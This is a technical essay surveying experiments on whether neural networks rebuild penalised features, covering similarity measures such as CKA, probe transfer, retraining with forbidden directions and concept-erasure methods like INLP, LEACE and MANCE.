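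*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrects for this by shuffling the rows of Y, so that each input in one network is paired with a random input in the other. Many such shuffles show the range of scores expected by chance, and any score within that range becomes zero. If researchers search all pairs of layers for the best match, they have to repeat the search for every shuffle, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. These corrections removed most of the evidence from global measures such as CKA that larger networks converge on similar representations, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

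*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a debiased version of CKA that also reduces the problem. But Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no formula can estimate CKA from a limited sample without bias. They study a related distance that can be estimated without bias, though they don't claim it is better in general. According to earlier work that they cite, this distance reflects the average difference between the signals that linear readers extract for random tasks. We may learn little from this average about a single feature, such as the background.

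### Transferring a probe

To test for one feature, researchers can train a probe on the old network and apply it to the new one without refitting. The result depends only on how the new activations vary along the probe's direction. In the toy network, a probe for water that reads unit 1 still has an AUROC of 1 after we stretch unit 2 or add the large unit, even though CKA is low in both cases. The probe also still works after the 45-degree rotation. But when we swap the two units, it reads the bird instead of the background, and its AUROC falls to 0.5.

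If the old probe still works on pictures where bird and background disagree, something close to the old feature probably still lies along the old direction. If the probe fails, the feature may have moved to another direction rather than disappeared. For example, in *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) trained a linear decoder on a network's hidden activations, then randomly changed the weights in ways that preserved the network's outputs. The decoder quickly became inaccurate.

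One remedy is to rotate the new activations to fit the old ones as closely as possible, using pictures without background labels, and then apply the old probe to other pictures. Finding this rotation is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and the remaining distance between the two sets of activations is a measure of their similarity. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which this distance generally tracked changes in behaviour better than CKA did. Allowing any linear map instead of a rotation would make the test easier to pass, because the old probe could then succeed wherever the background was linearly readable, even if the new layer arranged its inputs quite differently.

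### The same outputs from different representations

Braun and colleagues also worked out exactly how freely a network can rearrange its hidden activations in the simple case of a linear network with one hidden layer, W₂W₁x. They describe every pair of weight matrices that fits the training data as well as possible. The hidden layer must preserve the information that the output needs, and W₂ must be able to cancel everything else. Within those limits, almost any arrangement of the hidden activations is possible. For a network that had learned the positions of items in a hierarchy, the researchers chose weights that made the hidden activations form the shape of an elephant without changing the network's outputs on the training items.

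Most of this freedom disappears if the weights must also be as small as possible. Braun and colleagues prove that the best-fitting solutions with the smallest total squared weights all have the same dot products between the inputs' hidden-layer representations. These representations can differ only by rotations and reflections, so any two have a CKA of 1. Requiring the network to tolerate small random errors in its weights also fixes the dot products, though generally at different values, while requiring it to tolerate noise in its inputs does not fix them.

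The proofs do not cover networks with nonlinear units, but the researchers repeated the demonstration with a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations on 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants while keeping the predicted digit the same for every training image. Keeping the predictions the same is a weaker condition than keeping the outputs identical, because the scores behind the predictions could change.

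A low CKA score can't show that a network has learned a new feature, because a penalty may only have changed how the network stores the old one. Ordinary training often favours small weights, which may be one reason separately trained networks resemble each other.

Trained networks can also have very different representations and still make many of the same mistakes. In *Exploring new ways*, Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to have a hidden layer unlike an earlier network's, and CKA at intermediate layers fell almost to zero. They compared the networks' mistakes using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when the overlap is what chance would produce and 1 when it is complete. Kappa fell only from 0.52 for pairs of networks trained normally to between 0.44 and 0.46. Some of the overlap may come from pictures that are hard for any classifier, and the study did not identify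 which features the new networks used.

### Swapping a cue in the input

Two networks can also have identical hidden activations and use them differently. In the last row of the table, the copy takes its score from the bird instead of the background. The cosine, the matched units, CKA and the old probe all give perfect scores, because they measure only the hidden layer.

Researchers can detect this difference with a behavioural test, in which they keep the bird, replace land with water, and record how much the score changes. The original toy network's score rises by 4, while the copy's doesn't change. The paired pictures that Fel and colleagues used to find the background direction are suitable for this test.

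The test doesn't depend on how the network represents the background, so it gives the same result for the first four copies in the table. It can also give the same result for two networks that use different parts of the background. If one relies on blue water and the other on ripples, replacing the whole background may change both scores equally. Changing only the colour would distinguish them. The replacement also must not change the bird's outline or lighting, because either could affect the score.

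A swap can't detect a feature that the network still represents but doesn't use, so researchers also need to train a new probe to find it.

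## Experiments that train a new network with the old feature forbidden

A penalised network may recover a feature from traces left in its weights. To rule this out, researchers can train a new network from scratch on the same data and forbid the solution the first network found. If the old feature appears again, training has rebuilt it from the data. The result depends heavily on whether the researchers forbid parts of the input, directions in the weights, or patterns of activation.

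### Forbidding parts of the input

An early method, find-another-explanation, comes from Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*. It uses the input gradient, which lists how quickly a network's prediction would change if each entry of the input, such as each pixel, rose slightly. Ross first trains a network normally and marks the entries with the largest gradients in each training example. The usual cutoff was 67% of the largest gradient, which marked about 2–5% of the entries. A new network then trains with the extra penalty

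λ Σₙ Σ_d A(n,d) · (∂/∂x(n,d) Σₖ log p(n,k))²,

where x(n,d) is entry d of example n, A(n,d) is 1 if that entry is marked and 0 if not, and p(n,k) is the probability that the network gives to class k. After each round, Ross adds the new network's largest gradients to the marks and trains another network.

Ross tested this on pictures of five by five pixels in which two rules separated the classes equally well. In one class, the four corners always had the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Normally trained networks consistently learned the corner rule. When Ross penalised the pixels that the first network had used, the second network learned the top-row rule instead. A third network, penalised for using either set of pixels, did no better than guessing. Ross had raised λ from a thousand to a million for that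 round, and warns that a penalty this strong makes the accuracy hard to interpret.

The method also worked on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner of each picture. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network was right on 99.6% of the training pictures but only 55% of the test pictures. The same kind of network reached 96% on digits without squares. A single round of find-another-explanation brought test accuracy back to that baseline, although nobody had specified that the squares were misleading.

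In the last round, however, some networks began to use the squares again. By then the penalty also applied to pixels that earlier networks had used to read the digits. As the penalty covers more pixels, it has less effect on which cue a network uses.

Sometimes the marks cover every feature after a single round. Ross gives the example of points in a plane, with one class at the top right and the other at the bottom left. Either coordinate alone separates the classes, but the first network learns a diagonal boundary that uses both. Both coordinates are then marked on every example, so later networks face a uniform penalty that does not push them towards a different solution. To fix this, Ross trained two networks at the same time and penalised the squared cosine between their input gradients. One learned a horizontal boundary and the other a vertical one.

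A penalty on the input has an important advantage over one on an internal direction, because the network can't move the grey square to other pixels as it can move a feature to other hidden units. But the input gradient describes only the effect of small changes. A network can respond weakly to a slightly lighter square and still respond strongly to a much lighter one, so the test with random shades is better evidence than the gradients that the network stopped relying on the square.

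Morwani and colleagues also forbade part of a fixed input, with a method called OrthoP. They trained a small classifier with one hidden layer on the 2,048 activations that a fixed network, already trained on ImageNet, produces for each picture. Then they found the few directions that mattered most in the classifier's first-layer weights, projected those directions out of the inputs, and trained a second classifier on what was left.

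On the ordinary version of Waterbirds, Morwani and colleagues first checked how much the original classifier depended on three of these directions. They combined one picture's activations along those directions with another picture's activations in the other 2,045 dimensions. The classifier gave the first picture's label 91.5% of the time, close to its 91.9% accuracy on unmixed pictures, so it made almost no use of the other dimensions. Yet they report that a new classifier trained without the three directions was still highly accurate. The activations must therefore have contained enough information for the task both along the three directions and outside them.

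The second classifier made somewhat different mistakes from the first. When two classifiers were trained normally on Waterbirds, 97% of the mistakes made by the more accurate one were also made by the other. With OrthoP, this fell to 85%. But the two classifiers' scores for pictures of the same class remained closely correlated, though the correlation fell from 0.997 to 0.938 on Waterbirds and to between 0.79 and 0.91 on the three other datasets.

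Morwani and colleagues prove, under the same idealised conditions as their simplicity-bias result, that the two classifiers would use entirely different features if the features were independent within each class. The correlation within each class would then be zero. The high correlations suggest that the remaining directions carried features closely related to the removed ones. Pictures that are hard for any classifier may also account for some of the agreement.

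### Forbidding directions in the weights

Yunis applied a similar idea to every layer but the last. A weight matrix W can be split into simple parts by singular value decomposition,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures the input along one direction vᵢ, multiplies that by the singular value σᵢ, and writes the result along an output direction uᵢ. The parts are ordered from the largest σ to the smallest, and the first few often produce most of the output. Yunis therefore treats the leading directions as the network's most important features.

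After training a network, he collects the three leading input directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ of each layer as the rows of a matrix Vᵀ. He then resets the weights and trains again, replacing each gradient ∇W with

∇W(I − VVᵀ),

which removes the part of the update that would make the layer respond to the collected directions. He applies the same projection to the weights themselves. After each round, he adds three more directions per layer to the list.

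He tested the method on MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset that Shah and colleagues introduced in 2020. Each example joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class always pairs a 0 with a car, and the other always pairs a 1 with a truck. Either half is enough to predict the label, but ordinary networks use only the digit. According to Yunis, Shah and colleagues found that larger networks, standard regularisation and training on deliberately altered inputs did not change this.

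Yunis trained a four-layer network for up to 50 rounds and tested it by swapping one half of the input, either the digit (0 or 1) or the vehicle (car or truck). In the early rounds, swapping the digits caused errors on nearly all examples, while swapping the vehicles had almost no effect. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles raised the error to 60% and then above 70%, while swapping the digits mattered much less. The networks fitted the training examples almost perfectly in every round. Their errors on new examples increased, as expected if they had moved to a harder cue, though one figure caption in the thesis gives the opposite direction.

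In the first round, the top two directions of the first layer were templates for the digits. Over the following rounds, they became detectors for finer and finer curves in the digits and responded little to the photographs. The networks began using the vehicles only after the ban had removed most of the usable patterns in the digit half. For many rounds before that, each new network relearned a variant of the rejected cue, because a digit contains many slightly different patterns of light and dark that each predict the label.

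Two comparisons support this account. Yunis also flattened each layer's gradient into one long list and removed its component along the old directions, flattened the same way. The networks never learned much about the vehicles, probably because this rule excludes almost nothing. Networks trained with Muon, an optimiser that gives more weight to weaker directions in the gradient, did not learn the vehicles either. So neither repeating the training nor strengthening the minor directions was enough to change the cue.

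Probes give much weaker evidence than the swap test that the cue changed. Yunis trained a probe to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of five networks together. It was right 65.1% of the time for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for networks from late rounds, but the late figure has an uncertainty of 3.9 percentage points, almost as large as the difference.

The ban probably worked mainly through the first layer, where the inputs are pixels. A forbidden direction there is a fixed pattern of light and dark, so the ban applies to the same pattern in every later network. In deeper layers the inputs are learned units, and a new network can represent the same feature with different units that the ban doesn't cover. Banning directions in the first layer alone would test this explanation.

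### Did the larger networks rediscover the same features?

On larger image classifiers, the ban made little difference. Yunis used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, and trained ten of them in sequence on ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. After each one, he barred the leading directions that made up 5% of the total of each layer's singular values. To see how much the ten networks had learned between them, he joined their activations and trained a linear probe on them to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a different set of photographs.

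| Networks | Accuracy of the probe on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network four times as wide | 0.251 |
| Ten ordinary networks from different starting weights | 0.298 |
| Ten networks, each barred from its predecessors' directions | 0.304 |
| Ten networks with a penalty on CKA | 0.357 |

The ordinary reruns did much better than the single wide network, even though the wide network had more weights. The ban improved on the reruns' result by only 0.006, with uncertainties of 0.003 and 0.004 on the two figures. Linear CKA was about the same between the barred networks as between the reruns. CKA doesn't change when units are reordered, so Yunis concludes that the barred networks very likely found permuted versions of the same features.

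The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. Suppose a layer represents ten independent features with equal variance, and the first is the forbidden one. A new network trained without the restriction might keep the first feature and replace the tenth with a new one. A new network trained with the restriction might keep the tenth and replace the first. Both new layers share nine of their ten features with the old layer, so each has a linear CKA of 0.9 with it, even though only the unrestricted network has the forbidden feature.

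Equal CKA therefore shows that, by this measure, the ban made the networks no more varied than reruns, but they may still have avoided the forbidden features. The accuracy on CIFAR-100 doesn't show whether they did either, because it measures how much useful information the ten networks hold together, not which features any one of them relies on.

The comparison is also complicated because the reruns started from different weights, whereas the barred networks all started from the same ones. If networks with the same starting weights would otherwise have been more alike, the ban may have made them differ about as much as a new random start does. Comparing the barred networks with ordinary networks from the same start would show how much the ban contributed.

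An exact permuted copy is also impossible if the ban includes the first layer. Reordering the hidden units changes the first weight matrix from W to PW, where P is the reordering, but not the pixels that the matrix reads. If W responds to a pattern v, so does PW, because PWv is Wv in a different order. The ban requires the response to v to be zero. Yunis tried the ban on different sets of layers, and this argument applies only to those that included the first. In deeper layers, a permuted copy can satisfy the ban if its reordered input directions are perpendicular to the old ones.

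In image classifiers like ResNet-18, a ban on one kernel's direction may also leave an equivalent kernel available. A kernel is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the picture to produce a map of responses. Suppose one three-by-three kernel has 1, 0, −1 in its top row and zeros elsewhere, and another has 1, 0, −1 in its bottom row and zeros elsewhere. Their dot product is zero, so they are perpendicular, but both detect the same vertical edges. Apart from the border of the picture, their maps are identical except for a shift of two rows. *Kernel Orthogonality does not necessarily imply a Decrease in Feature Map Redundancy in CNNs* (Belmekki et al., 2024) makes the general point that perpendicular kernels can still produce redundant maps.

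One could test whether the rejected features came back by recording the old network's response along each forbidden direction and trying to predict it linearly from the new network's activations on the same pictures. If the prediction worked as well for networks trained with the ban as for networks retrained without it, the features would have returned, whichever units carried them. If it worked much less well, the ban would have removed something that CKA did not detect. A swap test would be more direct, but it requires knowing what each direction represents, and natural photographs seldom separate into two halves as neatly as MNIST-CIFAR images do.

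### Penalising similar activations

Yunis next used CKA as a penalty. At each training step he picked one of the earlier networks at random, gave it the same pictures as the new network, and added their average CKA at selected layers to the loss. This raised the accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 0.298 to 0.357. He reports the best of many penalty settings, which somewhat favours the method, but the gain is more than ten times the uncertainty of either figure. A linear probe could evidently use more information from the new networks than from ordinary reruns. The result doesn't identify that information, or show that any particular old feature had gone.

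Wald and colleagues used a stricter penalty for most of their experiments. They trained a linear layer to predict the new network's activations from the old network's, while training the new network to make those predictions fail. The new network can't avoid this penalty by reordering, rotating or stretching the old activations, because a linear layer can learn to do all three. The penalty also covers features that the old network spread over many units.

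In the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the penalty worked best on middle layers. Early and late layers stayed more similar to the old network's, and the similarity tended to rise again after the next step that reduced image resolution. Networks trained in separate sequences, each to avoid a different earlier network, resembled one another even less than they resembled the networks they had to avoid. So the penalty did not push them all towards the same second solution.

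These large differences in activations only slightly reduced the overlap between the networks' mistakes. The averaged predictions of two networks were right 95.5–95.7% of the time, compared with 95.4% without the penalty. The individual networks were about as accurate as those trained without it.

A network could pass even their test while still using the old feature. Suppose f is 1 for a water background and −1 for land, and the old layer represents only f. Let g be another property that is equally often 1 and −1 and is independent of f. If the new layer represents g and the product fg, neither is correlated with f, so a linear prediction from the old layer fails completely. But the next layer can recover the background exactly:

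|g + fg| − 1 = f.

If f is 1, the two activations are equal and the formula gives 1, and if f is −1, they cancel and it gives −1. Two ReLU units are enough to calculate the absolute value. There is no evidence that the classifiers did this, but it would fit a pattern of activations that differ sharply at the penalised layer and become more alike later. A simpler explanation is that the late layers have to represent the same ten classes, so they can't differ much whatever features the network uses.

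### Why the same penalty did not help language models

Yunis then tried the CKA penalty on small language models. He trained groups of six on simple stories, averaged their predictions, and tested them on articles from Simple English Wikipedia. He scored them by cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the word that comes next. As in the image experiments, six ordinary reruns did better on the articles than a single model three times as wide. But none of his methods for making the six models more different clearly improved on those reruns.

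| How later models trained | Cross-entropy on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Normally | 7.68 |
| With a penalty on CKA | 7.69 |
| With one of four variants of that penalty | 7.69 to 7.72 |
| With a reward for predictions unlike an earlier model's | 7.66 to 7.69 |
| With more weight on words an earlier model predicted poorly | 7.65 to 7.66 |
| With more weight on words where an earlier model was uncertain | 7.65 |

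The uncertainties range from 0.01 to 0.05, so none of these differences means much. The variants tested possible reasons for the failure. Two of them, neither of which helped, changed how the activations were compared. One averaged them over the whole sequence, in case the model was satisfying the penalty by moving information between words. The other applied a different random projection at each step, so that training could not hide the similarity in fixed coordinates.

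The penalty made the activations less alike. To see whether it also changed how the models worked, Yunis compared the gradients of their task loss at the same layers, which show how the activations would have to change to improve each prediction. In the image classifiers, the CKA penalty made both the activations and the gradients less similar. In the language models, it made only the activations less similar, and the gradients stayed about as similar as they were between ordinary reruns. He concludes that the language models had satisfied the penalty without changing much about how they made predictions.

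His explanation is that image classification leaves a network with spare capacity, because there are few classes and the training examples are easy to fit. A language model needs much more of its capacity for the task and never reaches zero error, so switching to genuinely different features would hurt its performance more. Rearranging the old ones may therefore be the least damaging response to the penalty.

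However, similar gradients are not conclusive evidence that two language models use the same features. At the output, the gradient for each word is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with a 1 for the correct word and zeros elsewhere. The second list is the same for any two models trained on the same text. When a word is hard to predict, both models give it a low probability, so the shared list dominates both gradients and can make them look similar. A fitted image classifier rarely gives the correct label a low probability, so the comparison between images and language may partly reflect the difficulty of the tasks.

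Working directly on the predictions avoids the problem of rearranged activations, because two models with different predictions must compute different functions. But rewarding disagreement encourages the new model to reject an earlier model's correct answers as well as its mistakes. Yunis suggests that the gains from useful disagreement and the losses from harmful disagreement roughly cancelled. The weighted losses don't reward disagreement for its own sake, but he suspects that the difficult words define much the same task as the full text, so that a model concentrating on them learns much the same solution.

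### When the network gives up the penalised property

In some experiments the penalised property does not come back in another form. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, trained image classifiers with a penalty on class selectivity, the tendency of a unit to respond to one class more than to the others. They measured it as

(a − b)/(a + b),

where a is a unit's average activation for the class it responds to most and b is its average activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. One that responds equally to every class scores 0.

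They averaged this index over the units in each layer, then over all layers except the output, and penalised the result. On CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, while reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around two percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than two points.

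These networks could have reduced the penalty just by rotating their activations. If a dog detector is spread over several units, each unit is less selective, but a suitable combination of them responds to dogs as strongly as before. To test for this, Leavitt and Morcos compared penalised and ordinary networks using a distance based on canonical correlation, which ignores rotations. They found them further apart than two penalised networks were from each other, which a rotation alone would not have caused. They also searched for the combinations of units with the highest possible selectivity, and concluded that the penalty had reduced selectivity in those combinations too.

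The size of the reduction is good evidence that training can remove a property instead of moving it. The penalty covered almost every unit, so shifting selectivity from one hidden unit to another did not help. But class selectivity is a way of arranging information about the class, and the networks must still have had plenty of that information to classify the pictures. The task did not require the property they lost. A spurious cue is harder to remove because using it lowers the training loss, and the alternatives may be harder to learn.

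A network can also replace the penalised cue with another that is no better. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) studied this using UrbanCars, a set of pictures in which the task is to recognise the type of car. The background and a second object near the car both usually match the right answer, so a network can use either as a spurious cue. Several training methods designed to reduce reliance on one of these cues made networks rely more on the other.

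Here the network came to rely more on the other spurious cue, rather than relearning the original one in another form. The training error that the original cue used to reduce was still there, and the other cue was an easy way to reduce it. The same thing happened in the MNIST-CIFAR experiment when the networks finally moved from digits to vehicles, except that the vehicles were the cue Yunis hoped they would learn. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to test the substitute as well as the cue they penalised. In UrbanCars, a network could seem improved on a test that changed only the background, even though it had become more dependent on the object beside the car.

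## Experiments that erase a concept from finished representations

When a penalised network keeps using a feature, training may have moved or rebuilt it. Researchers can rule out both by leaving the weights unchanged. They collect a trained network's activations, edit them to remove a concept, and train new probes on the edited activations. Any information a probe can still recover was present before the edit. These experiments therefore show what information a network could fall back on when a penalty begins, but not whether training would make use of it.

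### Removing one gender direction

Much of this work uses word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a direction that tracks gender, and many words that aren't gendered by definition, such as "nurse" and "hero", still lie towards one end of it. One early method for reducing this bias sets the projection of every such word on the gender direction to zero. Another trains the vectors to concentrate gender information in a single coordinate, which users can then drop.

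*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested both debiasing methods. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words, as measured by the original direction, and used a clustering algorithm to split their debiased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the words' original gender 92.5% of the time for the first method and 85.6% for the second. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the gender of 4,000 others with 88.9% and 96.5% accuracy, respectively.

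Deleting one coordinate barely changes how similar most pairs of words are. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

These results show that the rest of the vector predicts the deleted coordinate, but not that it contains a second gender coordinate. The most female words included "petite" and "bra", and the most male ones included "rookie" and "training camp", so an algorithm could separate many of them by topic. A program that screens résumés could still discriminate by using such topics in place of gender.

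### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed INLP (iterative nullspace projection), which learns the directions to remove from the data. For a concept with two values, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Replace every representation x with x − (x·w)w/‖w‖², which leaves this classifier nothing to read.
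3. Train a new classifier on the edited representations and remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until new classifiers do no better than guessing.

Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones because the edited representations no longer vary in those directions. In the experiments, the researchers set the number of rounds in advance.

A linear classifier could initially tell the vectors of male and female words apart perfectly. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", reduced its accuracy to 80.7%. Ten rounds of INLP reduced it to 54.4%, and 35 rounds to 49.3%. The words no longer formed two clusters by gender, though professions still tended to have neighbours with the same bias as before. A small neural network with one hidden layer could still recover gender 85.0% of the time.

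The researchers then removed gender from representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict the person's profession. They ran 300 rounds on representations from BERT, an early language model. This roughly halved the average difference between how often the classifier was right about men and women in the same profession, from 0.184 to 0.095, and lowered its accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%.

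Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender takes up dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions. In the biography experiment, however, each round used people from only one randomly chosen profession, so that gender would be hard to detect within individual professions as well as across the whole collection. Some of the 300 directions may therefore separate men from women in only a few of the 28 professions.

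### One edit that stops every linear predictor

*LEACE* (2023), which introduced the erasure method of that name, proves that linear predictors can achieve no lower average loss than a constant prediction exactly when every class has the same average representation. This holds for any loss that is convex in the prediction, including the usual ones for training classifiers.

The proof in one direction is short. With a convex loss, a predictor's average loss over a class is at least the loss at its average prediction for that class. If the predictor is linear, that average prediction equals its prediction for the class's average representation. So if all classes have the same average representation, they also have the same average prediction, and a predictor that always outputs this value does at least as well as the original.

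Among all the linear edits that make the averages equal, possibly with a constant shift, LEACE changes the representations least, in mean squared distance. For two classes, let δ be the difference between their average representations, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. If Σ is invertible, the edit is

r(x) = x − δ · [w·(x − μ)] / (w·δ), where w = Σ⁻¹δ.

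LEACE reads the concept with the vector w and subtracts it along the direction δ. INLP uses the same direction for both, which can leave some of the concept behind. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) analyse a case with two activations in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. S is a hidden quantity that is positive for water backgrounds and negative for land, and N is an unrelated quantity. Both are normally distributed with variance one, and the activations are (S + N, N).

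Water and land pictures differ on average only in the first activation, so δ lies along (1, 0). The best linear classifier has weights w = (1, −1), because (S + N) − N = S. LEACE subtracts S from the first activation and leaves (N, N), which contains nothing about the background. The first round of INLP removes the component along (1, −1) and leaves S/2 + N in both activations, from which a second linear classifier can still identify the background 65% of the time. A second round removes the rest of S but also deletes N.

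*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that once activations are rescaled to vary equally in all directions, LEACE needs to remove at most one direction to erase a two-valued concept. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single projection along the difference between class averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, which removed 35 directions, and it changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

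One of several gaps in the guarantee is that it covers only average loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still rank the classes well. Suppose a score is 0 for every land picture, 1 for nine out of ten water pictures and −9 for the tenth. Both classes average zero, but the score ranks a water picture above a land picture 90% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.9.

Non-linear predictors can also use differences between classes that don't appear in the averages. In the earlier example, a layer holds only g and fg, where f is the background and g is an unrelated property. Both activations average zero for water and for land, so LEACE changes nothing, but multiplying them gives f exactly.

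The estimates of the class averages also have to be accurate. Jin and colleagues simulated 1,024 activations, of which only one determined the label, and removed the estimated difference between the class averages. When they estimated this difference from 100 examples, a new linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.88 on other examples. When they used 8,000 examples, it reached 0.57.

Editing one layer leaves the concept in earlier layers, and later layers can turn a non-linear trace of the concept into a new linear direction. *LEACE* therefore also proposes editing every layer in turn. Further training can separate the class averages again, and the original guarantee doesn't cover the new representations.

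### The number of rounds doesn't count copies

Thirty-five rounds of INLP do not imply 35 copies of gender, because the number of rounds can differ between layers that contain the same information. If the layer in the two-activation example held (S, N) instead of (S + N, N), one round would be enough instead of two. The information would be the same, because subtracting the second activation from the first in (S + N, N) recovers S. Jin and colleagues prove that the number of rounds rises from one to two when any non-zero multiple of N is mixed into the first activation, although removing one suitable direction erases the concept completely in both layers.

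With more units, a single hidden quantity can take more rounds. Let g₁, g₂, g₃ and g₄ be independent normal quantities with variance one, and let the sign of

S = (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)/2

determine the background. If the four units hold these quantities, the best linear classifier weights them equally and one round of INLP removes S. Now multiply the units by 1, 2, 3 and 4. The classifier has to give the larger units smaller weights, and removing its direction no longer removes all of S. The table shows how accurately a new least-squares classifier, trained on unlimited data, identifies the background.

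| Rounds of INLP | Units of equal size | Units multiplied by 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 76% |
| 2 | 50% | 62% |
| 3 | 50% | 54% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |

Only the scale of the units has changed, but the count has gone from one to four. LEACE would still need only one edit.

The number of INLP rounds can also be lower than the number of copies. If all four units hold exact copies of S, a classifier trained with weight decay weights them equally. Removing its direction sets all four to zero, so INLP takes one round, as it would for a single unit. A direct penalty on one of those units would leave the other three untouched.

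Jin and colleagues found larger changes in the number of rounds when the label consisted of two hidden quantities. In an eight-dimensional layer, the method needed two rounds in the original coordinates and eight in each of 50 versions that mixed the coordinates and stretched some at least three times as much as others. A variant of the method that accounts for the covariance of the activations needed two rounds every time.

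They also tested a trained video model, V-JEPA2, using its features to predict whether a hand was touching an object. Before erasure, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.822, with or without an invertible change of coordinates. After ten rounds of erasure, a new probe scored 0.665 in the original coordinates and an average of 0.776 in the changed ones. The score was higher in the changed coordinates in all 25 comparisons, though these used only five changes of coordinates. In another test, rescaling the features to equal variance, a common precaution, did not remove the effect.

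INLP is still useful as an eraser despite this criticism. The count also measures how many successive projections can be applied, in one particular set of coordinates, before a linear reader can no longer recover the feature. That matters if developers plan to ban directions one at a time, as Yunis did. But the count can't show whether the network had many copies of the feature or one quantity mixed unevenly across its units.

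### Removing a different feature by mistake

A probe for one concept may rely on a correlated concept. Suppose the background matches the bird type in 90% of pictures. One activation encodes the bird type as 1 or −1, and another encodes the background as 1 or −1 plus noise with variance one. A least-squares probe for the background gives the background activation a weight of 0.26 and the bird activation a weight of 0.59. Projecting out the probe's direction therefore removes more information about the bird than about the background.

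*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) examined probes in a setting designed to make learning only the intended concept as easy as possible. The trained probe still gave some weight to other features, so using it to erase the concept can also remove part of those features. If a classifier gets worse after the erasure, the loss of those other features may be the cause, so the drop is poor evidence that the classifier was using the concept.

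More careful probing can't fully solve this. In the example, the bird alone predicts the background 90% of the time, so any edit that prevents every linear predictor from recovering the background must change the bird activation too. Ravfogel and colleagues found that erasure reduced accuracy more when the concepts were correlated. They used INLP to remove race, as indicated by dialect, from a classifier of happy and sad tweets. When each dialect made up half of both classes, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English, it fell from 84% to 67%. Some of the lost accuracy presumably came from using dialect as a cue.

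### Erasing what non-linear predictors can read

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) removed gender from word vectors using kernels, which let a linear method work with non-linear combinations of activations, such as their products. They then tested whether classifiers using the same kernel or a different one could recover gender. After erasure with polynomial kernels, a classifier with the same settings averaged 59% accuracy, but a polynomial classifier with other settings reached 98%. A network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever of seven kernels or kernel combinations they had used for the erasure. Blocking one kind of non-linear classifier gave almost no protection against most of the others.

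In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) instead looked for a projection that gives each group the same distribution of representations, matching its spread and shape as well as its average. They tested it on 768-dimensional BERT representations of biographies, using non-linear probes and non-linear profession classifiers.

| Dimensions kept | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
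|---|---|---|
| 768 (no erasure) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. Bringing gender prediction close to that level required deleting more than 600 dimensions and lowered accuracy on profession by 14.5 percentage points. But neither the number of deleted dimensions nor the number of INLP rounds is a count of the copies of gender. For example, to remove f from a layer that holds g and fg, a projection must delete one of the two activations entirely, although neither is a copy of f.

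More recent work has caused less damage by editing each representation separately. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) assume that real activations lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the layer. Their method trains a small neural network to predict the concept and uses its gradient to find a change that would weaken the prediction. It keeps only the part of that change along directions in which the representation's nearest neighbours differ from one another. It then moves the representation a short distance and repeats these steps, retraining the network periodically.

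The researchers tested MANCE on 13 language models and three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). After LEACE, a new non-linear probe was on average 19.1 percentage points more accurate than guessing. Adding MANCE reduced this to 1.5 points. After INLP, adding MANCE reduced it from 15.2 points to 1.8. These averages exclude the few cases where accuracy on a separate concept that the researchers wanted to keep, such as profession, fell by more than one point.

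Gender was harder to separate from profession. A stronger version of MANCE reduced the gender probe to chance on only three of the 13 models when profession accuracy could drop by at most one point, and on 12 when it could drop by up to five.

The figures may be somewhat optimistic, since the researchers used results on the test examples to choose the best stage of each erasure. MANCE also trains against a small neural network and is then tested against another. Given the failures with kernels, it would be useful to know whether a very different predictor could still recover the concept.

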